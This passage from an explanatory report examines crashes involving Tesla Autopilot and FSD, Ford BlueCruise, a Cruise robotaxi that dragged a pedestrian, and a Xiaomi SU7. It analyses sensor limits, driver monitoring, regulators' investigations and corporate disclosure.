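None of these changes helps the car detect a fire truck. Tesla also did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, as the NTSB had been asking it to do since 2017. The third change addresses a gap that the Delray Beach crash exposed, since that driver had switched Autopilot on only ten seconds before the impact.

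NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry, RQ24-009, on the day it closed the main investigation. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons. Cars with the update had already been in 20 crashes of the same three types, nine of them frontal. Part of the remedy was optional, and NHTSA's testers found that drivers could easily reverse it, even while driving. When the testers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference between the updated and older software in when warnings began. That suggests the update did little to make warnings start earlier in cars without a working cabin camera.

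Twenty crashes in a few months show that the recall did not eliminate the problem, but they do not show that it failed. To tell whether crashes became rarer, NHTSA needs to know how far the cars drove with and without the update, and it asked Tesla for those mileages in May 2024. Its public findings remain preliminary. Tesla had updated 98.8 percent of the recalled cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not measure whether the update works.

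Public crash records do not settle the question either. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three additional fatal US crashes for which Tesla had reported that Autopilot or its more capable Full Self-Driving system was on. Redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about such crashes.

### Key Largo and the Benavides verdict

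In 2025, a jury considered how to divide blame for a crash between an inattentive driver and a permissive design. On an April night in 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The road ended at a T-intersection. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

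McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible and that no car at the time would have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it elsewhere, and that its marketing had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much.

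In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In the Banner case, by contrast, a Florida appeals court had refused earlier that year to let the family seek punitive damages.

The Key Largo crash is weak evidence about whether Autopilot could detect a stopped vehicle, because the driver, McGee, was pressing the accelerator, which changes what the car will do. It is better evidence on the issue NHTSA raised, because the jury held Tesla partly responsible for a design that made inattention easier, even though McGee never denied that he should have been watching the road.

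### Two crashes with Ford's hands-free system

Two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise suggest that weak driver monitoring and unsuitable roads are not the whole problem. BlueCruise is also a Level 2 system, but it uses a camera to monitor the driver's eyes and allows hands-free driving only on certain limited-access highways that Ford has mapped. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, killing three people in total. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates both crashes.

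The first crash was on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the center lane for unknown reasons, and its driver was probably very drunk. The Ford hit it at 75 mph without braking. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds, but the Ford's driver was looking at the center screen for directions to a charging station.

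The driver monitoring system had alerted the driver twice in the last half minute, yet it rated him attentive in the final five seconds. It gave an alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat, keeping his eyes off the road 96 percent of the time without triggering an alert.

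The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Both drivers died when the Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Ford's driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19, about twice the legal limit, and was probably holding a phone up in front of her. The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road because it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same direction. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

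This Ford recorded what its sensors detected in the last two seconds before impact. They first tracked a moving vehicle about 71 meters ahead and to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. Then, for more than a second, they detected nothing in the lane. The Elantra first appeared in the record 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 meters away. The software rated its confidence in that detection at 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The camera software never registered a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from radar alone. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds.

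Even with earlier detection, the cruise control might not have slowed the car. Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph to avoid false alarms, which are more likely at high speed because the car has to assess objects from farther away. Emergency braking was a separate system with no such cutoff, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to brake for a stopped vehicle at highway speed in the dark.

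The reason for the cutoff is sound, but combining it with hands-free driving is harder to defend. Ford's BlueCruise allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, they could do so even though the cruise control would not respond to a stopped vehicle, one of the deadliest hazards they could meet. The owner's manual did not mention the cutoff. Drivers could also switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise.

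The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it also listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stopped Honda. In Philadelphia, it also listed the driver's speeding and Ford's failure to tie its speed-limiting function properly to BlueCruise. The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on and improve the monitoring, and that the US Department of Transportation write guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what a system can handle.

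The emergency braking had done well in safety tests, but those tests were run at speeds too low to reveal the problem. The US program tested braking for a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and the European program at up to about 50 mph. The new federal standard, which takes effect for most vehicles in September 2029, requires cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least to start braking at up to 90 mph, including at night. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had braked at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 75 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the lower speed would have cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

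### People hit stopped emergency vehicles too

Drivers without any automation also hit emergency vehicles and the people working around them. The Emergency Responder Safety Institute, a US group that tracks these deaths, counted 65 responders, including tow-truck operators, struck and killed at roadside incidents in 2021. NHTSA's 16 Autopilot crashes occurred over four years and involved one death.

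These numbers cannot be used to tell who is safer, because the first is a count of deaths among responders and the second is a count of crashes into vehicles. The groups also differ greatly in size, with about 830,000 Teslas in the investigation and hundreds of millions of other vehicles on US roads. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each group encountered a blocked lane on the same kind of highway, and no one records that.

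The crash counts are also incomplete. Tesla generally receives automatic reports only when an airbag or similar device goes off, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators called.

In Culver City, San Antonio and Philadelphia, a human driver just ahead of the automated car steered around the same stopped vehicle moments earlier, though the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. These cases are a biased sample for comparing automated cars with human drivers. If the driver ahead had hit the stopped vehicle, the crash would have entered the records as an ordinary one, and the automated car behind might never have been involved.

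Broader comparisons offer little evidence that driver assistance prevents or causes crashes. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only features such as emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often. The study covered all kinds of crashes, so it does not show whether such systems do worse with stopped vehicles and better in other situations.

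### How drivers' rescues disappear from the record

Tesla responded to the Culver City findings by telling Fortune (2019) that "Tesla owners have driven billions of miles with Autopilot engaged" and that its data showed they were safer than drivers without it. Even if that was true, the comparison measured the combined safety of the driver and the software. The rate of crashes into stopped vehicles is the product of how often one blocks the lane, how often the software fails to respond, and how often the driver then fails to respond too.

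Suppose two systems each drive a billion miles and meet a blocked lane once every 100,000 miles, or 10,000 times each (these figures are invented).

- System A fails in half of these encounters, or 5,000 times. Its drivers know that it is unreliable and watch closely, so they prevent all but one crash in every 1,000 failures. It has 5 crashes.
- System B fails in 5 percent, or 500 times. Its drivers have learned to trust it and miss one failure in 100. It also has 5 crashes.

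Systems A and B each have one crash into a stopped vehicle per 200 million miles, although B's software is ten times better at handling stopped vehicles. Without drivers, A would have 5,000 of these crashes over the same distance and B would have 500. Better software can also fail to reduce crashes if drivers become less attentive as fast as it improves.

The number of times drivers have avoided a stopped vehicle after the software failed to respond is missing, but data from cars could help to supply it. The driver-monitoring module in Ford's cars already saves data after a crash and when a driver brakes suddenly with BlueCruise on. A company that collected such records from its whole fleet and checked which ones involved a stopped vehicle could count many of the times its software failed and nobody was hurt. The count would still miss drivers who noticed the vehicle early and changed lanes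 gently, who are probably the majority.

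## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped for about a twentieth of a second, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The robotaxi had nobody inside, so unlike the Teslas and Fords in the highway crashes, it had no driver who could have compensated for a software error.

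The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) that had run driverless taxis in the city since September 2021. After the crash, two firms working for Cruise investigated. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed what the car had done. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission but blacked out much of Exponent's technical detail. Smith criticizes those redactions in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024) used no data beyond the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and judged the car much more harshly than Exponent did.

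### From the crosswalk to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi was waiting at a red light on Market Street, next to a Nissan Sentra and on its right. The light turned green, and both cars drove toward the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. The pedestrian stepped into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. She seemed to be signaling to that traffic and did not appear to look toward the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

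The table counts time from the moment the robotaxi first touched her.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The robotaxi's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
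| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | It hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to move again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Not given | The software registers a problem with the car's wheels and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The robotaxi stops for good |

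### Why the software did not expect the first collision

The robotaxi detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before hitting her and labeled her correctly until the Nissan struck her, so the kind of label changes seen in the Tempe crash played no part at this stage. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its forecasts for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But according to Exponent, the software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path. It predicted that neither would, and the car kept accelerating.

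Software could compare the forecasts for every pair of road users, but most of the collisions it predicted on a city street would never happen. Ten road users make 45 pairs, and people often stand in front of approaching cars whose drivers then brake. A robotaxi that braked hard for every such pair would constantly brake unnecessarily. Slowing down a little, or just not speeding up, would be much less disruptive.

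By a rough calculation, the robotaxi would probably have stopped in time if it had held the speed of about 15 mph it was traveling at when the pedestrian paused. It would have been about 10 meters from the point of impact when she landed in its lane, instead of 6.5. A car going 15 mph can stop in a little over 3 meters of hard braking, so, allowing for a short delay in the brakes, the software would have had about 0.8 seconds to respond. In the actual crash, it sent a braking command 0.53 seconds after she landed.

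Koopman also objects that the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was in its lane. It did so because its model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect the pedestrian, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken that rule. The law's wording leaves room for argument, since she did clear the lane as predicted. The safety objection is stronger than the legal one, because a car that speeds up relying on a forecast has less time to react if the forecast is wrong.

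Cruise's staff thought nobody could have planned for this crash. In internal messages, they called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical." Their view was reasonable as far as the exact sequence of events, since few engineers would think to test a scene in which one car carries a person on its hood and throws her in front of another.

But the software only had to allow for a person stuck in the middle of the road coming back into its lane, not foresee the exact sequence of events. A person could do that in more ordinary ways. Koopman suggests, for example, that if the pedestrian had noticed the Nissan coming, she might have run back toward the sidewalk, across the robotaxi's path.

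### How the robotaxi lost track of her

Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the robotaxi's software was detecting and labeling the pedestrian only intermittently. The published version of Exponent's report omits most of the explanation. As she tumbled over the hood, she probably looked too different from the upright pedestrians in most training data, and her sudden change of speed and direction probably did not fit the smooth movement that tracking software is designed to follow.

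The software last labeled the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It braked for an object in the road ahead but did not connect that object to the woman it had tracked for more than half a minute. Koopman compares this to forgetting her. The software could instead have assumed that she was still nearby and slowed the car until it detected her again. A car that slowed sharply whenever a pedestrian disappeared behind a van or bus would make little progress, but pedestrians disappear just after being hit by a car rarely enough to justify the delay in those cases.

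Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had commanded the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so software that reacted only after she landed would have braked too late to avoid her completely. The robotaxi did not command the brakes until 0.25 seconds before impact, and it slowed by only half a mile per hour before hitting her. Braking between those two moments could have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

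The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the deadline, which is a long time for a computer. But Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The robotaxi traveled about 23 meters between the Nissan's impact and its own. If the software had taken a full second to respond and then braked at a moderate 3 meters per second squared, the car would have stopped in about 18 meters. Exponent's reason may be in the redacted passages, but the published numbers support Koopman's argument that the car had time to stop. Cruise went further than its consultant in its public summary, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her."

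### What an attentive driver would have done

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's place would probably have hit the pedestrian. It cited research in which drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Stopping from the robotaxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, so a driver would have needed at least 3.1 seconds. The Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. A driver who reacted only when she landed could not have avoided hitting her, because drivers take more than a second to respond even to a hazard they expect.

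Adding the two times overstates how hard it was to stop, because a braking car covers less ground each second than one that keeps its speed. By Exponent's braking deadline, a driver who began braking within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have stopped just in time. That is close to the fast end of the range, so a very alert driver might have avoided the pedestrian, but an average driver would probably still have hit her.

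A driver who had slowed down earlier would have had a much better chance. The pedestrian paused in the Nissan's lane 3.9 seconds before the deadline, enough time for even the slowest drivers in Exponent's range. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an attentive driver would slow down for a person stranded in the next lane.

Exponent cites research suggesting that a potential hazard usually calls for no change in driving. It also accepts that some drivers would have reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian and others would not. Koopman emphasizes the drivers who would have reacted. Neither estimates how many drivers would have slowed before the Nissan hit her. Many careful drivers would probably have at least stopped accelerating, but the evidence does not show whether a typical driver would have avoided the collision.

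Koopman also complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent credits the software with a confident forecast when it accelerates toward a pedestrian, but then compares its failure to avoid her with the limits of a human driver. Exponent lists surprise, glare and the windshield pillar among the reasons a person might have missed the danger. A robotaxi with lidar and cameras on all sides should have much less trouble with glare and pillars. Developers often present those sensors and fast reactions as the main safety advantage of automated cars, so it seems fair to expect the car to use them.

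### How a frontal collision became a side impact

The robotaxi's most serious failures came after it hit the pedestrian. Cruise had programmed its cars to choose a response to each collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there in some cases, and pull over to the outermost lane, away from moving traffic, in others.

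The software used the tracks of nearby objects just before the impact to determine where it had occurred. The pedestrian was so close and so low that the car's body hid all but one of her legs from the lidar, and that leg was raised and bent toward the neighboring lane. The track therefore put her beside the car instead of in front of it, and the software recorded a side impact. It treated that as less severe than a frontal impact and commanded the car to pull over.

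The software had lost its label for the woman as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect whether the car drove on, because the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. This makes the design harder to defend, since Cruise's rules allowed the car to keep driving after hitting a possible pedestrian as long as the impact seemed to be on the side.

A mapping error also contributed. The robotaxi had stopped in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the car drove on to find an acceptable place to stop. With a correct map, it would apparently have stayed where it was, despite misclassifying the collision as a side impact. Koopman accepts that the map contributed but argues that every map contains errors, so a car's safety after a collision should not depend on its map.

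The camera and the wheels provided more evidence that something was wrong. A camera on the left side of the car captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never labeled or tracked them. Exponent's public account gives no reason, but training data probably contains very few images of legs sticking out from under the car that carries the camera.

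As the robotaxi pulled forward, the pedestrian's body resisted its movement, which activated the traction control 3.8 seconds after impact. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the software registered a "degraded state" (reduced ability to drive) and began to stop the car. The software never recognized that a person was underneath. If the wheels had turned normally, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

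Together, these clues, only seconds after a pedestrian had disappeared directly ahead, pointed strongly to a person under the car. The software handled them separately, as a collision, a brief detection and a wheel problem. Each could have had an innocent explanation on its own, since a wheel can slip on a wet road and a detector can briefly mistake an object for a leg.

Exponent writes that an alert and attentive driver would have known at this point that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without finding out more, and Koopman agrees. The Nissan's driver left the scene, but a hit-and-run driver is not a suitable standard for judging a robotaxi.

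### Why the car was programmed to pull over

Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, or stable stop, away from traffic. A car stopped in a lane can be hit by another vehicle or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving quickly after a collision.

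The rule works only if the software has correctly detected what is around the car, and a collision makes that less likely. Whatever the car has hit may be too close for its sensors to see clearly, and may have just moved in a way the tracking software could not follow. Moving when the car should have waited is also a much worse mistake than waiting unnecessarily, because it can drag someone along the road rather than block a lane for a while.

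Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could have helped. They were connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps." Quinn Emanuel could not interview the remote workers to confirm this.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote help and not move until the position of every nearby person is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. Waiting even ten seconds would probably have let someone at Cruise see that the car should stay still, but it would not have guaranteed the right decision. Cruise's response team first classified the crash as minor, apparently based on information from the remote staff. A rule that keeps the car still after any contact with a possible pedestrian depends less on someone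 interpreting a video correctly within a few seconds.

Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or brake, and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman therefore describes the crash in terms of functional insufficiency.

### Disclosure, recall and GM's exit

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day, Cruise staff tried to show regulators a video of it, but connection problems interrupted several of the meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging themselves in briefings with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The company also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars and said that, with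 the update, the car would have stayed still after the impact (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). The chief executive and other senior staff left, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false report to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, in addition to an earlier $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, 2024). GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, citing increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand (GM, 2024).

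### An "edge case" and the overall record

On October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until the cars could better detect people close to or underneath them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case."

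Vogt was right that it was rare. In a later review, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury one to ten times per 100 million miles. The RAND report gives a rate of about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. The comparison is loose because many reported injuries are minor, but it shows that a fleet with this fault could still be safer overall than human drivers if it did well enough in everything else.

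Still, the overall record was the wrong basis for this decision. It can help a city decide whether to allow robotaxis at all, but Cruise had to decide whether to keep operating cars with a dangerous fault it had just discovered, when grounding them until it had a software fix would have removed the risk. Vogt and West also made their decision about three weeks before the company estimated how often the problem might recur. At the rate it eventually calculated, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have such a collision between once every ten weeks and once every two years.

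Cruise's driving record could not have revealed the fault in advance either. Quinn Emanuel, citing the company, describes the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. At the rate Cruise estimated for such collisions, a fleet with this fault would have a 61 to 95 percent chance of covering that distance without one.

Those miles contained even less evidence about what the cars would do after hitting a person. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, describes a review of 2,759 Cruise reports on avoiding pedestrians and on behavior after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one. (Three of the five caused injuries, so Cruise's claim of a first injury may rest on a narrower definition.)

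The reports therefore contain more than a thousand examples of a car trying to avoid a pedestrian, but only five of how a car responded after hitting one. Five is far too few to test a safety rule, because a system that responded wrongly to 45 percent of such collisions would still have a 5 percent chance of responding correctly to all five. The number of examples in which a person was lying in front of the car's bumper is even smaller.

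More driving adds examples of pedestrian collisions very slowly, and better software makes them even rarer because the car hits fewer pedestrians. Most human drivers have never hit a pedestrian either, but they know they should stop and look if they do. A robotaxi's designers have to think of the situation and test for it. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks doing this by searching its past driving data and running extensive simulations. It could have simulated a person lying under the front bumper before it sent cars out without drivers.

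## Driver assistance in glare, fog and roadworks, 2023 to 2026

Eight weeks after the Cruise crash, Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on a highway near Rimrock, Arizona, to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y hit her at high speed and killed her. The car was using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that steers on city streets as well as highways. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

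The Tesla's cameras had a poor view of the stopped cars and people on foot, both common at the scene of a highway crash. Video from the car shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead, according to Carscoops.

### What glare, fog and darkness do to sensors

Each pixel in a camera can record only a limited range of brightness. When the sun is low and straight ahead, a short exposure keeps the sky from turning white but leaves a person in shadow almost black, and a long exposure does the opposite. Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, processing cannot recover the lost detail. Dust on the lens or windshield also scatters sunlight across the picture. InsideEVs' *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'* collects complaints from Tesla owners, one of whom described FSD misreading a yellow traffic light with the sun on it. Such reports are anecdotal but consistent with these camera limitations.

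Fog scatters away some of the light traveling from an object to the camera and adds gray light, so the object's contrast falls exponentially with distance. Here, visibility (V) is the distance at which an object keeps 5 percent of its contrast, so at distance d it keeps 0.05^(d/V). With a visibility of 100 meters, a car 50 meters away keeps about 22 percent of its contrast, and one 75 meters away keeps about 11 percent. A hard stop from 65 mph takes about 60 meters, so the software has to detect the car while it is still faint. Airborne dust has much the same effect.

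In darkness, the camera receives less light. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly by about its square root, so the error is about 1 percent for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and about 10 percent for one that collects 100. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

Lidar works well at night, but fog scatters its laser light much as it scatters visible light, because the wavelengths are close. The pulse also has to cross the fog twice. When visibility is 100 meters, only about 5 percent of the usual signal returns from an object 50 meters away, and droplets near the car can reflect enough light to look like an object.

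Radar is the sensor least affected by fog, dust and glare. Its waves are about 4 millimeters long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. But radar still has trouble with stationary objects, as described earlier. At Rimrock, the hazards were stopped cars and a person on foot, so an ordinary car radar might not have prevented the crash either.

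### Recognizing a poor view

If a camera-based system detects nothing ahead, the road may be empty or the camera may be failing to capture what is there. To tell the difference, the software can count pixels at maximum brightness, measure how far ahead lane markings remain sharp, or compare the camera's output with that of another type of sensor. Developers can also train a classifier on images of fog, glare and dust.

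Tesla appears to use such classifiers. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks the company about two programs called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker." For each, it requests the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training data, the threshold for triggering, and the counts of correct and false alarms. The threshold involves the same trade-off as in emergency braking. Setting it too low makes the car warn so often that the driver learns to ignore the warning, while setting it too high means the warning comes late or never.

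In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked the company why. Tesla may have wanted to annoy drivers less, but a silent yellow message is easy to miss, particularly for a driver squinting into the sun.

A warning also has to come early enough. NHTSA's letter divides the process into intervals: from when fog or glare comes into view until the system recognizes it, from then until the system decides whether to keep driving, and from the alert until the system switches off. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 meters each second.

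Slowing down would gain time without requiring the software to identify any obstacle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop within 60 meters from about 45 mph, but not from 65 mph. A system could choose a speed to match how far it sees, as careful drivers do in fog, but it would have to estimate that distance, not just detect that the view is poor.

### NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving

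NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024. Tesla had reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the one that killed Story, according to Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, by the time it closed this first phase on March 18, 2026. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and expanded it from 2.4 million to 3.2 million cars. The agency must make this upgrade before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

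The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect when its camera's view is poor and warn the driver appropriately. As in the investigation that led to Autopilot's driver-engagement recall, NHTSA is focusing on the support the system gives its driver. This support matters more in glare or fog because the driver may not know that the car has a problem. For example, a driver wearing sunglasses may see the road well enough while the camera image is mostly white.

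In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the software had either missed the conditions impairing the cameras or given no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarizes the first phase, adds that Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Failing to track a vehicle ahead is more basic than missing the side of a trailer, because driver assistance spends most of a highway trip following the vehicle ahead.

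On June 28, 2024, Tesla started work on an update to its detection of poor visibility. This was seven months after the Rimrock crash and one day after Tesla submitted its report on the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and that the available data raised concerns about the updated version too.

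Tesla has also described "direct photon counting," which it said eliminates the effects of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the software reads raw light values from the sensor instead of a picture processed for human eyes. That could preserve detail that the processing would discard in very bright or very dark areas, but it could not restore detail in pixels that had reached their maximum value, or contrast lost in fog. In April 2026, Tesla executives told investors that the company had changed the cameras on older cars to address the problem, according to Transport Topics.

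The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is examining six more recent incidents.

NHTSA's letter of July 2, 2026, contains 24 requests. In one, the agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asks whether each implies that FSD can do more than it can. Musk wrote in one of them that FSD "can operate in all conditions," in reply to a post with a video in which FSD was said to struggle in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over when visibility worsens.

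Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the requests to September 23 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the investigation was still open and NHTSA had announced no recall.

### The Xiaomi crash at a roadworks diversion

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in China's Anhui province, and caught fire. The crash killed three university students, as Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. The car had been using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's driver assistance system for highways. Repairs had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into another lane.

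Xiaomi gave the car's data to the police and published some of it. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) lists the main events.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27:17 | Driver assistance is switched on, with the car at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 10:44:24 | The system detects an obstacle, warns the driver and begins to slow down |
| 10:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and brakes at 31 percent |
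| 10:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right and brakes at 38 percent |
| 10:44:26 to 10:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h (60 mph) |

The driver therefore had two to four seconds between the warning and the impact, during which the car covered roughly 60 to 120 meters at the recorded speeds. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the driver took over, which would make the total time near the upper end of that range. Stopping from 116 km/h would have taken about 122 meters with a 1.5-second reaction time and maximum braking, so the driver probably could not have stopped in time, despite taking over within about a second.

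The car could have braked sooner than the driver because it did not need human reaction time. Braking hard from the moment of the warning, it would have stopped in about 74 meters. That would have avoided the crash if the barrier was 120 meters away, or reduced the impact speed to about 50 km/h, roughly half the actual speed, if it was 60 meters away. But this version of the SU7 had no lidar, and Xiaomi said afterward that its emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

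Barriers are hard for this kind of software because they are everywhere on an expressway. Thousands of them run along the edge of the road, where a car should pass them at full speed, and at a diversion one crosses the lane. A map made before the repairs will show a clear road. The system could have slowed down earlier for the signs and cones that normally come before roadworks, but it was apparently still traveling at 116 km/h when it detected the obstacle. (Waymo's robotaxis have also had trouble with freeway construction zones.)

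The driver may not have been ready to take over either. According to Fortune (2025), the car had issued alerts earlier in the trip because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel. All of these details come from Xiaomi, which has a stake in who is blamed. Tongling's authorities set up their own investigation.

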